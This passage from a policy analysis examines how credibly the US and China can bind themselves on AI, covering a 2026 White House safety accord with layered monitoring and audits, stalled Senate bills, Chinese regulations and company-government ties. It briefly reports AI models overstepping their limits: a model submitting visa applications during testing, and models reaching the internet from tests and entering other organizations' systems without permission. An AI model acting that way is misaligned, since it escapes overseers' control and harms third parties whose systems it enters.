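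### How far Washington will bind itself

On September 29, 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

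The accord created no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks says the companies are now "accepting responsibility".

The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place. They also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

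These deadlines make the commitments slightly more credible, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline to finish, and the published commitments do not require a company to release the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A Chinese official would object that the accord is about whether models behave safely, so full compliance would reveal nothing about how the Pentagon uses them.

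The government has been somewhat firmer about accidents. In October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents and said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The channel with Beijing depends on such domestic reporting, because Washington can only pass on accidents it knows about.

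Congress could turn such requests into law, but in the autumn of 2026 it did not. Senate negotiators had discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A Republican objection stopped a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate also blocked a "kill switch" bill that the Republican John Kennedy tried to pass by unanimous consent (The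 Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). One senator can defeat such a request, so Kennedy's failure does not show how a full vote would go.

Republicans will no longer control the Congress that convenes in January 2027, which makes a law more likely, but Trump can still veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle to consensus before the election.

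The annual defense bill may be a better route, because presidents rarely want to veto it and Congress has already used it to endorse human control over nuclear weapons. A clause could deny money to any system that starts a major military operation without a person's approval. That would cover roughly what Bessent says Trump promised Xi, and an official who ignored it would be breaking American law. The clause could let the president suspend the ban if China cheated, but only after the intelligence committees had seen the evidence. That would make it harder for a president to use an invented Chinese breach as an excuse.

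### Rules and party policy in China

China already has something like the registration system on CSET's list. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilize people. These requirements burden Chinese companies, but they are weak evidence of restraint toward the United States because they largely serve to control what citizens read. The rules also exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, which leaves out military systems and unreleased models.

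Party policy has moved toward safety in more general terms. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments much like those American companies had given the White House.

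Xi could break a promise to Trump without violating any of these rules. Chinese law constrains companies and junior officials far more than it constrains the party's leaders, who can have it changed without fearing a hostile vote in the legislature. An American statute is harder to get but a stronger signal, because Congress can refuse to pass or change it.

A party document that repeated the promise could still be informative. Xi instructed nobody when he spoke privately to Trump, whereas the leadership uses published directives to tell ministries, companies and officers what it expects, and would have to tell them all again if it withdrew one. Foreign governments can also see when the wording changes, as it did with Xi's promise on coal. If the next major party or military document on AI requires people to take part in major military decisions, Beijing will have given better evidence than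 any it has offered so far. Rules for the armed forces may remain secret, though, so the absence of such a rule from public documents would not prove that none exists.

### Promises about technology that companies own

Trump and Xi made promises about systems that private companies mostly build and run. Patell and Guest discuss this as an objection to their own paper, which addresses the US government. They answer that the government can buy what the companies make, that the government and the companies may grow closer, and that foreign rivals may assume they are already close. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

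A company can unintentionally undermine the credibility of a government's promise. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. If one of those organizations had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or American espionage. A truthful denial from Washington would have done little to help Beijing decide, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also have denied it.

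Company restraint is also poor evidence of government restraint. *Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until a competitor had released a comparable model as a costly signal, which it was, but only of Anthropic's own intentions. The company later resisted Pentagon demands to loosen its safeguards on military use. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, labeled it a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Other companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed agreements with the Pentagon. Beijing could reasonably learn more from this dispute than from Bessent's interview, because the dispute showed that the US government was prepared to penalize an important supplier for insisting on limits.

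The September accord does not cover all of the Pentagon's suppliers, since Microsoft and Amazon are not among its six signatories. A government can make more credible promises about what it controls directly: the systems its armed forces buy, the orders its officers follow and the accidents it requires companies to report. For everything else, it can promise to investigate and punish. China would find it harder than the United States to blame an independent company, because most foreigners assume that the Communist Party could have stopped the company.
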